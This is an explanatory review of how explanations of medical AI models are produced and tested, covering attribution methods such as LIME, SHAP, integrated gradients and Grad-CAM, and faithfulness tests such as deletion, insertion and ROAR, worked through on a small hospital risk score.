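# Faithful, stable and clinically meaningful explanations of AI models, and the trade-offs between them

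## What is an explanation of a medical AI model, and what can be asked of it?

A medical AI model is a computer program that turns data about a patient into a prediction, such as the probability of a disease. Developers fit the model to past cases instead of writing its rules by hand, and the result is often too complicated for anyone to follow. An explanation is an account of why the model produced its output, for one patient or in general. People who use or inspect such models want the explanation to reflect what the model relied on, to stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and to make sense to a clinician making a decision. An explanation can meet one of these demands while failing another.

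The input to a medical AI model is always a set of numbers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) uses a small neural network that takes eight facts about a woman of Pima heritage, including her age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returns a diabetes risk between 0 and 1. A model for images takes the brightness of every pixel, passes the values through many layers of arithmetic and returns a label ("pneumonia") or a probability. The output comes without a reason, and looking inside the model doesn't help much, because even a small network has many adjustable weights. A second network in the same paper, which predicts law students' grades from only three inputs, has 941, and deep networks have millions.

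An accurate model may still work for the wrong reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) describes models for pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. Such a pattern, which predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it, is called a shortcut. The model scores well on old images but fails on patients without a drain, who need it most.

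### Two routes to an explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. With an interpretable model, the model's own structure is the explanation. Examples include a points score that a nurse could add up and an additive model, which sums one curve per input. Some neural networks are also designed to be interpretable, by routing their predictions through named clinical concepts or stored example images. Post-hoc methods dominate in radiology because, as Aktas and colleagues note, many of the tools now used there are black boxes.

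Lundberg and Lee (2017) say in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. This is hard to dispute for a five-line points score, but less clear for larger models labelled "interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat that label as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models that weights some words above others. Researchers took the weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this.

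Most post-hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. When the inputs are pixels and the numbers appear as a heatmap, the result is a saliency map.

A model small enough to check by hand shows what such numbers mean. Let a hospital compute

risk score = 2L + H + 0A

where L is 1 if the patient has raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and 0 if not, H is 1 for a raised heart rate, and A is 1 for age over 80. The model receives the patient's age, but age makes no difference to the score. A patient with all three scores 3. A patient with none of them scores 0. Of the difference of 3, lactate accounts for 2, heart rate for 1 and age for nothing, so the attribution is (2, 1, 0). Nobody needs a post-hoc method for a model like this. Its use is that the right answer is known beforehand.

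The patient with none of the three findings serves as the baseline, which supplies the values that replace inputs when a method "removes" them. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain that an attribution needs a baseline because attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing it with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition in photographs. Choosing a baseline can be awkward in medicine. Zero is a natural choice when the input records only whether lactate is raised, but if the model took the raw measurement, no living patient would have a value of zero.

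### How the main post-hoc methods get their numbers

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one patient. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the case as a list of components that are present: symptoms, words in a note, or patches of an image. The method switches off random subsets of these components and records the model's output for each variant. It weights each variant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real case and σ is a width that the user sets, so variants closer to the real case count more. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms to these results, and the coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. On the hospital score, LIME would recover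 2, 1 and 0, since the model is already linear. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the patient, no linear model will describe it well there.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the inputs, and a coalition is any subset of them. For each coalition S that lacks input i, the method computes how much the output changes when i joins, and it averages these changes with fixed weights:

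φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The weights average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added one at a time. In the hospital score, lactate contributes 2 points in every order, so its average is also 2. If the model added another point only when lactate and heart rate were both raised, that point would go to whichever of the two was added later. Averaging would split it equally between them, giving contributions of (2.5, 1.5, 0), which total 4.

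The attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also show that for a linear model with independent inputs, each attribution is the weight times the distance of the input from its average, w(x − E[x]). With a baseline of zero, that gives (2, 1, 0) again. But SHAP's usual baseline is the average patient, so if half of a hospital's patients have raised lactate and a fifth have a raised heart rate, the same patient gets (1, 0.8, 0). Neither answer is wrong, because the first compares the patient with one whose inputs are all zero and the second with the average patient.

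Computing input gradients requires access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight indicates the pixel's importance. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients, and the saliency map shows their absolute values.

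However, a gradient describes the model only in the immediate surroundings of the patient. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output of 1 is entirely due to the input. Similarly, if a risk model levelled off at high lactate, the gradient would attribute less of the risk to lactate in sicker patients. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the patient. These attributions also sum to the difference in output between the two, and an input that the function does not depend on, like age in the hospital score, always gets zero.

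Two carefully designed methods can still explain the same output differently. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, which both have a baseline of zero and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input that equals 1, because it alone determines the output along the path from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley rule assigns half the credit to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

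Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is one of the most common sources of heatmaps in radiology. It works on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where a visual pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of a diagnosis's score, such as the score for "pneumonia", with respect to every cell. They average the gradients within each map to get its weight, add up the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero. The heatmap therefore shows only evidence for the diagnosis. The grid is small, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and software stretches it over the image. On a chest radiograph 35 centimetres wide, each cell covers 2.5 centimetres, so the heatmap is less precise than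 its smooth appearance suggests.

A counterfactual explanation gives no list of contributions. It names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* finds it by searching for a new input x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible, where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real patient x. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The distance adds up the changes in all inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies between people, and this tends to leave most inputs untouched. For one woman in the diabetes data the result was that a two-hour insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a score of 0.51. Another would have needed different values of both glucose and insulin. If the hospital score raised an alarm at 2 points, the counterfactual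 for the patient with 3 would be "without the raised lactate, no alarm", since removing either of the other findings alone leaves the alarm on. Such statements are about the score and not about the body. The method includes no model of cause and effect, so it cannot promise that a treatment which moved the insulin level would also lower the woman's chance of diabetes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

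An explanation of the earlier patient's score of 3 would be false of this model if it credited one point each to lactate, heart rate and age, because the score is still 3 when the patient's age is changed to 50. A doctor would probably accept the explanation anyway, since the points add up to the score and severe illness is more dangerous in the very old.

Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about language software, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine usually means how well it agrees with what an expert would point to. The explanation (1, 1, 1) is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by staff of the US Food and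 Drug Administration (FDA), describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the print is faithful because it shows what the classifier uses, even though the print has nothing to do with the tumour.

Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right cannot show that it is faithful. They can check it against their medical knowledge but not against the model, since they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that better user performance cannot show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights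 had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

For the same reason, people cannot tell just by looking at a strange explanation whether the model or the explanation is flawed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, makes this point. An explanation that looks reassuring is more dangerous than a strange one because people are less likely to investigate it.

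Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which the explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input, and to ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

### Stability and clinical meaning

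Stability is how little an explanation changes when something irrelevant changes. Lago and colleagues tested two relatives of Grad-CAM on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They lowered the simulated X-ray dose and rotated the images. The detection model's accuracy held steady, but the heatmaps shifted noticeably. One of the rotations they show, 50 degrees, is more than any radiographer would produce by accident. Differences in dose are routine, though, and a radiologist who saw the highlighted region move from one exposure to the next would not know which heatmap to believe.

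That definition is limited to irrelevant changes because a faithful explanation has to change if a small change in the data makes the model rely on different grounds. The irrelevant change may be in the patient's data (input stability) or come from retraining the model with another random seed or sample (retraining stability). Retraining is a particular concern with collinear features, which are inputs so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. A related question is how far different explanation methods give the same account of one model and one patient (cross-method agreement).

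An explanation is clinically meaningful if a clinician can understand it, check it against medical knowledge and use it in a decision about a patient. Lago and colleagues give the example of software that rates breast density. Its explanation should focus on the areas of dense tissue, because the clinician has to judge density. A heatmap over another part of the breast might look reasonable but wouldn't help. Length also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that even a linear model stops being understandable when hundreds of inputs contribute to the result. The attribution (2, 1, 0) easily meets this definition, since a doctor who doubts the alarm can repeat the lactate test.

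### Conflicting names

The original papers often use other names for these properties, or use the same names for different properties. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that some works use "stability" or even "fidelity" for what others call "robustness". Jacovi and Goldberg list "accountability", "trustworthy", "descriptive" and "transparency" among the words used for faithfulness or a similar property. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 research seminar, records a talk in which Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, many of them synonymous or overlapping.

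| Word | Source | Meaning in that source |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Lago and colleagues | Slightly different inputs get similar explanations (input stability) |
| Consistency | Dembinsky and colleagues | Repeated runs give the same explanation; their word for input stability is "continuity" |
| Consistency | Lundberg and Lee | If a model changes so that an input contributes more, its attribution does not fall |
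| Sensitivity | Subhash and colleagues | How much the explanation changes when the input changes; low is usually good |
| Sensitivity | Sundararajan and colleagues | If patient and baseline differ in one input and get different outputs, that input has a non-zero attribution |

A product leaflet that promises "consistent" explanations could thus mean any of three things.

### Who wants explanations, and for what

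Developers want explanations to help them find and repair faults. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. That correlation would have made test accuracy look better, but an attribution would have listed the ID number among the model's reasons. Developers need faithfulness above all, and the explanation can be ugly or very technical because a specialist will read it. Auditors and regulators look for the same faults from outside, and they also have to compare products. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), the journal version of the FDA staff's proposal, offers them a standard scorecard for these comparisons.

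A clinician has one patient to consider and little time. An explanation should support appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Aktas and colleagues warn that a persuasive heatmap may strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They add that clinicians also judge new tools before a hospital adopts them and report anatomically absurd behaviour to developers. For these tasks, clinicians need the same things from an explanation as an auditor does.

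Patients may want to understand a decision, contest it, or learn what they could change to get a better result next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* sets out these aims for anyone subject to an automated decision. An explanation can serve one aim and not another. For example, a counterfactual about the number of pregnancies would let a woman correct an error in her record, but it wouldn't show her anything she could change. Subhash and colleagues similarly distinguish people who act on an explanation from people who use it to explore. If a patient is given a list of changes to reduce cardiac risk, every item needs to affect the model's output. A scientist looking for new protein interactions can tolerate false leads, which further work will rule out, and would rather have a long list than miss an interaction.

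## How can an explanation be tested against what the model relies on?

Most tests of faithfulness check a prediction derived from the explanation against what the model does. For example, if a patient gets a list of changes that should lower a risk score, anyone with access to the model can make those changes in the data, run the model again and see whether the score falls. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that there is usually no correct explanation to compare with instead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires claims about why a model behaves as it does to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove them wrong. A heatmap over the left lung does not meet that standard until someone specifies what should happen to the output when the left lung is covered.

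### Removing and adding inputs in order of importance

The deletion test checks a ranking. The tester sets the input with the highest attribution to its baseline value, then also the next highest, and so on until nothing of the patient is left, and records the output at every step. If xₖ is the patient after k such removals and n is the number of inputs, then

deletion score = [ f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) ] / (n + 1)

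A low score is good because when the explanation ranks the most important inputs first, the output falls sharply early on and the average is small. For images, researchers usually plot the outputs as a curve and report the area under it, which is equivalent to the average.

The insertion test runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the baseline and restores the patient's inputs, most important first, so a faithful ranking makes the output rise early and a high score is good. The hospital score 2L + H + 0A from the previous section (lactate, heart rate, age over 80) shows both tests at work on a patient with all three findings:

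| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Mean | Outputs during insertion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, H, A | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 |
| A, H, L | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 2.0 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1.0 |

Both tests correctly favour the ranking with lactate first. The average score over all six possible rankings is 1.5 for either test, and an explanation that does no better than this random baseline gives no information about the model. But the tests use only the order, so an explanation of (100, 1, 0) would score the same as the true (2, 1, 0), even though it greatly exaggerates the role of lactate.

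Some explanations give no ranking at all and simply mark a set of inputs as the reason, for example a few phrases in a discharge letter. For these, DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures in *ERASER* (2020), a benchmark for language models. With R as the marked set,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the inputs the model relies on should change the output a lot. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those inputs alone should be enough to produce the output. In the hospital score, marking only lactate gives a comprehensiveness of 2 and a sufficiency of 1, so the explanation is missing something. Marking lactate and heart rate gives the ideal values, 3 and 0, but so does marking all three inputs, even though age has no effect. Neither measure penalises marking unnecessary inputs, so an explanation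 that marks the whole letter gets a perfect result. The values therefore mean little without the size of the marked set.

### Predicting the size of the change

Infidelity checks the amounts as well as the order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E_I [ ( IᵀΦ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here Φ is the attribution and I is a random change to the patient's data. The term IᵀΦ is the sum of each input's change times its attribution, which is the change in output that the explanation predicts. The term f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change in the model's output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so a perfect score is zero.

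Suppose the tester removes one of the three hospital inputs at random. The attribution (2, 1, 0) predicts every result exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The plausible but unfaithful attribution (1, 1, 1) predicts a fall of 1 each time. This is 1 too low for lactate, right for heart rate and 1 too high for age, so its infidelity is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

If the tester always removes all three inputs together, however, both attributions predict a fall of 3, and both are right. The false explanation gets a perfect score. Yeh and colleagues prove the general version: when the only change is the jump from the patient to one fixed baseline, any attribution that adds up to the difference in output is optimal. They also show that other well-known methods are optimal for other changes. Tiny changes to one input at a time favour the plain gradient. Removing random subsets, with suitable weights,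 favours Shapley values. Their formula is thus less a neutral referee than a way to state a question exactly, and whoever chooses the changes has gone a long way towards choosing the winner. For images they suggest removing square patches, because scattered pixels take away little information while their neighbours remain. (The same paper defines max-sensitivity, a measure of stability.)

### Inputs that work together

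The hospital score is easy to explain because every input makes its own separate contribution. Consider instead an alarm that goes off, with an output of 1, only if lactate and heart rate are both raised. For a patient with both, removing lactate takes away the whole output, and so does removing heart rate. Each input seems to deserve full credit, but the credits would then add up to 2 and there is only 1 to share. The attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on what the tester removes:

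| What the tester removes | Best attribution to lactate and heart rate |
|---|---|
| One of the two, chosen at random | 1 and 1 |
| Always both together | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |
| Lactate, heart rate or both, equally often | ⅔ and ⅔ |

None of these is a mistake. A list of separate contributions cannot show that two inputs matter only in combination, so every such list misrepresents the alarm in some way. In the last row of the table, even the best attribution has an infidelity of 1/9.

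The deletion test has its own weakness here. Once lactate is removed, the output stays at 0, so the rankings "lactate, age, heart rate" and "lactate, heart rate, age" get the same score. An explanation could therefore omit heart rate, one of the two findings the alarm needs, without scoring lower. The insertion test distinguishes the two rankings, with outputs of 0, 0, 1, 1 when heart rate is second and 0, 0, 0, 1 when age is second. If either finding alone could set off the alarm, removing lactate would change nothing, and its comprehensiveness would be 0 even though lactate is sufficient. Running both tests is safer than relying on either one.

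### Patients the model has never seen

In all these tests, the tester has to replace the removed input with something. Zero works well in the hospital score, but a chest radiograph with a black square over the lower lung is unlike anything in the training data. If the predicted probability of pneumonia then falls, the square may have hidden the pneumonia, or the network may just respond erratically to black squares. This ambiguity is the main objection to removal tests.

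In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a standard image network that classified 76.68% of intact everyday photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects had survived, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy must have come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

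Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30% or more of each image's pixels with the average colour. A new network is trained on the altered images, and a larger fall in its accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times at each level and compared 18 variants of attribution methods with a random ranking and a simple edge-detecting filter. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network) did no better than the random ranking. The only methods that clearly beat it took the attributions from 15 noisy copies of the image and either squared them before averaging or computed their variance.

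There are good reasons to doubt that ROAR measures faithfulness, although this result is damning if it does. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set, more than how well it finds the features a particular model uses.

An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran in support of ROAR illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information about the label, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as these inputs were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs began to be removed, which Hooker and colleagues count as a success. But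 in their formula all 16 inputs share a common source of noise, and a model fitted by least squares uses the 12 "uninformative" inputs to subtract that noise from the other 4. A medical model might similarly rely on the overall brightness of a scan to correct a measurement, even though brightness has no connection with the disease. Retraining hides this reliance, because a new model can find another way to cancel the noise. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 inputs, even though ROAR was also correct that they carry no information about the label.

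Retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If an explanation method tends to mark the lung in pneumonia and the edge of the image in healthy patients, the network can predict the diagnosis from where pixels are missing. Accuracy then stays high, and a method that found the right region gets a bad score.

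The shape of the removed area affects a retrained network's accuracy even when that shape is unrelated to the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) removed half of each bird photograph in two ways, neither of which depended on the model. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that removing scattered ones hides very little, whereas a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head.

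Blurring an attribution map makes its top-ranked pixels clump together, so it should improve the ROAR score. But by the data processing inequality, it cannot make the map more informative about the model, since the blur filter has no access to the model. Across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, Song and colleagues found that blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. In ROAD, a later variant of the test that removes pixels differently, the count was 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect under ROAR, where Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method until smoothing the detailed maps removed the difference. The most popular heatmaps in radiology are blurry by construction, so blur may explain some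 of their good results on such benchmarks.

### Filling the gap more carefully

Another reply to the objection is to keep the model and make the replacement more realistic, for instance by using a generative model to fill the covered area with tissue that matches the surroundings. The image then looks normal, but the generative model may restore what the tester meant to remove. If the tester covers half a tumour, the generative model is likely to fill the gap with more tumour, because that best fits the visible half.

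Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this trade-off in every replacement they tried, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. Replacements that removed information well produced unrealistic images, and those that kept the image realistic left information behind. Inpainting with a generative model did not solve the problem. For most of the replacements, the network confidently classified even an image made entirely of the replacement, so the supposedly empty image counted as evidence for a class.

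The choice of replacement also determines which explanation method scores best. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 methods by deletion score on the same network and photographs, changing only the replacement. The ranking changed considerably, in both an older convolutional network and a newer vision transformer. They prove that this happens even in a linear model. If removal means setting an input to zero, the output changes by the input's weight times its value, and methods that multiply the two, such as integrated gradients, are optimal. If removal means adding random noise, the change in output doesn't depend on the input's original value, and the plain gradient is optimal. For example, with weights of 2 and 1 and values of 1 and 3, the second input is more important by the zero rule (3 against 2), while the first is twice as important by the noise rule.

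Insertion rankings were much steadier across replacements, but this is only limited reassurance. A method can do well at insertion simply by making the image recognisable quickly, and this advantage is much the same for every replacement. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from realistic, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from steps at which it was still reasonably normal.

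Picard and colleagues propose a separate replacement image for each network, found by optimisation so that all the signals in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. The image contains nothing the network can use, yet is not too unusual for it, and it balances these two aims better than the existing options. Because each network needs its own image, two hospitals comparing explanations of different models would not be measuring them in the same way.

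### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test in 2018 that removes nothing from the patient and damages the model instead. As Picard and colleagues describe it, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, progressively, and watches what happens to the attribution map. In a companion test, the tester trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, from which it can learn nothing real about the classes. If Φ(f, x) is the map for the trained model, Φ(f′, x) the map for the damaged one and S a measure of similarity between maps, then a high value of

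S( Φ(f, x), Φ(f′, x) )

is a failure, because the map has stayed the same while the thing it claims to explain has gone.

Suppose someone scrambles the weights of the hospital score so that it becomes 0L + H + 2A. The attribution should change from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2). A method that always puts the most alarming laboratory value first would still rank lactate first and so fail the test.

Guided backpropagation did fail. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found it acts as an edge detector, whatever the model has learned. This is especially dangerous in medical images, where the edges are the outlines of ribs, vessels and tumours, so a map of them looks anatomically sensible even if the network has learned nothing.

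Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A method that ranked all the inputs in reverse order of importance would pass, because that ranking also changes when the model's weights change. There is also no natural threshold for how similar two maps can be before the method fails. The test is still useful for ruling out methods, and it doesn't require choosing values to replace removed inputs.

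### Models whose reasoning is known

Testers who build the model themselves can know the correct explanation and compare other explanations with it. The hospital score is a very small example. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) does the same for image classification, using a synthetic model from which the correct attribution of every pixel can be derived. It reports two measures also used in diagnostic testing. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that really contribute, and recall is the share of contributing pixels that are highlighted. Each is reported separately for pixels that count towards the class and pixels that count against it.

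Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had good precision and recall for the pixels that counted towards the class. Their precision was poor for the pixels that counted against it, because many of the pixels they marked as contrary evidence were not. Their maps would therefore mislead a doctor who wanted to know why the model had nearly ruled out a disease, even though they would correctly show why it suspected one.

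Guided backpropagation did well on a known-answer test despite its poor result on the randomisation test, because a method that always marks edges will look accurate whenever the model happens to use edges. Success on a known-answer test may not carry over from a synthetic model to a large network trained on radiographs, for which nobody has the answers. Failure is more informative, because there is no obvious reason to trust a method on a complicated model if it explains a simple one incorrectly.

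### How much does a good score prove?

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2024) shows how hard these scores can be to interpret. Brima and Atemkeng tested explanations of a network that classified chest radiographs as normal, lung opacity or COVID-19. For each explanation method, they started with a completely blurred image, restored the pixels the method ranked highest, and plotted the network's probability for the class against the amount of information restored. In this kind of insertion test, a larger area under the curve is better. As a control, they restored pixels at random.

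| Method | Chest radiographs |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random mask | 0.683 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.639 |
| XRAI (ranks whole regions) | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 |

Grad-CAM did worse than chance. On a second task, classifying brain tumours in MRI slices, the random mask scored highest, at 0.705, and the best real method, ScoreCAM, scored 0.579. Yet when Brima and Atemkeng looked at the maps, they judged those from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM to be among the most focused and clinically interpretable.

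Either these heatmaps look good but are unfaithful, or the test is at fault. Brima and Atemkeng lean towards the second reading and suggest that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance. The bird photographs suggest a more systematic reason. Random pixels scattered over the whole image give a rough impression of everything in it, while a compact heatmap restores one region in detail and leaves the rest blurred. Scattered masks would then have an advantage in insertion tests for the same reason that solid blocks have one in ROAR. Another result from the same study supports this suspicion. When Brima and Atemkeng plotted the network's accuracy instead of its probability, XRAI came first on the radiographs with an area of only 0.055, and the other methods, including guided integrated gradients, which had won on probability, got 0.000. The data do not settle which reading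 is right, but they show that a random control is essential, because 0.594 would have looked like a respectable result without one.

Faithfulness metrics commonly disagree about which explanation methods are best. To find out how common this is, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC, described in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They applied 17 explanation methods to several networks and nine data sets, including retinal scans and three-dimensional medical images, and scored the results with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, for a total of 7,560 combinations. On images, integrated gradients ranked 5th of the 17 methods by insertion and 14th by deletion. A method for transformers that combines attention weights with relevance scores ranked first by three of the faithfulness metrics and last by a fourth.

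Klein and colleagues also tested statistically whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more than random numbers would. Agreement beat chance in most cases for some methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including simple occlusion (covering one part of the image at a time). The disagreement was similar across all the networks and data sets.

Some results were consistent enough to be useful. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from real data, was among the best methods for both faithfulness and stability. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP did badly on images by most faithfulness metrics, though better on small inputs. Grad-CAM was average on two-dimensional images and poor on three-dimensional ones, where its maps became even coarser. Klein and colleagues advise against using it on three-dimensional images, such as CT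 and MRI scans. But LATEC was designed only to compare methods with each other, so even the best of the 17 could be wrong about the model much of the time.

The same faithfulness metric can rank explanation methods differently depending on its settings. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) present *Quantus*, a software toolkit with 27 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness. In their demonstration, they keep the metric, the model and the explanations fixed and change only the value that replaces the removed pixels, which changes the ranking of four gradient-based methods. They remark that practitioners know about this sensitivity but rarely acknowledge it publicly, and they built warnings into the software. A brochure that reports "faithfulness 0.9" is therefore almost uninformative unless it also gives the metric, the replacement value and the score of a random map. Even a good score would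 not show that the model's reasons are medically sound, because that requires clinical evidence.

### What SHAP values can leave open

The difficulties so far concern measurement. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something about the explanations themselves. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, introduced earlier as local accuracy, with E[f(X)] for the average output over the baseline:

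Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The second property is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their inventors regarded as strengths.

The question is whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the model behaves near the patient. Would the risk fall if lactate were a little lower? Does the model react to this input at all? Bilodeau and colleagues treat this like a diagnostic test with a sensitivity and a specificity, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the description. They prove that for any rule that uses only the attribution,

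specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule for reading SHAP values can guarantee anything better than these.

An example with one input shows why. A baseline patient has a lactate of 1 and a predicted risk of 0.1, and a sick patient has a lactate of 4 and a predicted risk of 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to lactate to be 0.4, whatever the model predicts in between. If the risk climbs in a straight line, a fall in lactate from 4 to 3.5 would lower it to about 0.43. If the risk instead peaks at 0.7 for a lactate of 3 and then declines, the same fall would raise it to 0.6, yet the attribution would still be 0.4. That number correctly compares the patient with the baseline, but many users think it shows how the risk would change if the patient's lactate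 changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, but a value near zero does not in general imply that a criterion has no effect.

The theorem requires a range of possible values around the patient's, and a baseline that includes values outside the range that the question is about, which is nearly always the case. More importantly, it requires a family of possible models flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but the hospital score is not, because a straight line that rises in one place rises everywhere. Its attributions (2, 1, 0) therefore answer both kinds of question correctly. A network whose developers had constrained its output to increase with lactate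 would also avoid part of the problem, but they would already know the direction without SHAP.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also arises in networks trained on real data. They used five small tables of data and three sets of small images, with ten networks for each. They varied one input at a time around real examples to see how the network responded, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. The purely local methods (gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) were sometimes much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. These results show that the problem also occurs in trained networks, but the size of the effect in a clinical model is unknown because none of the data concerned patients.

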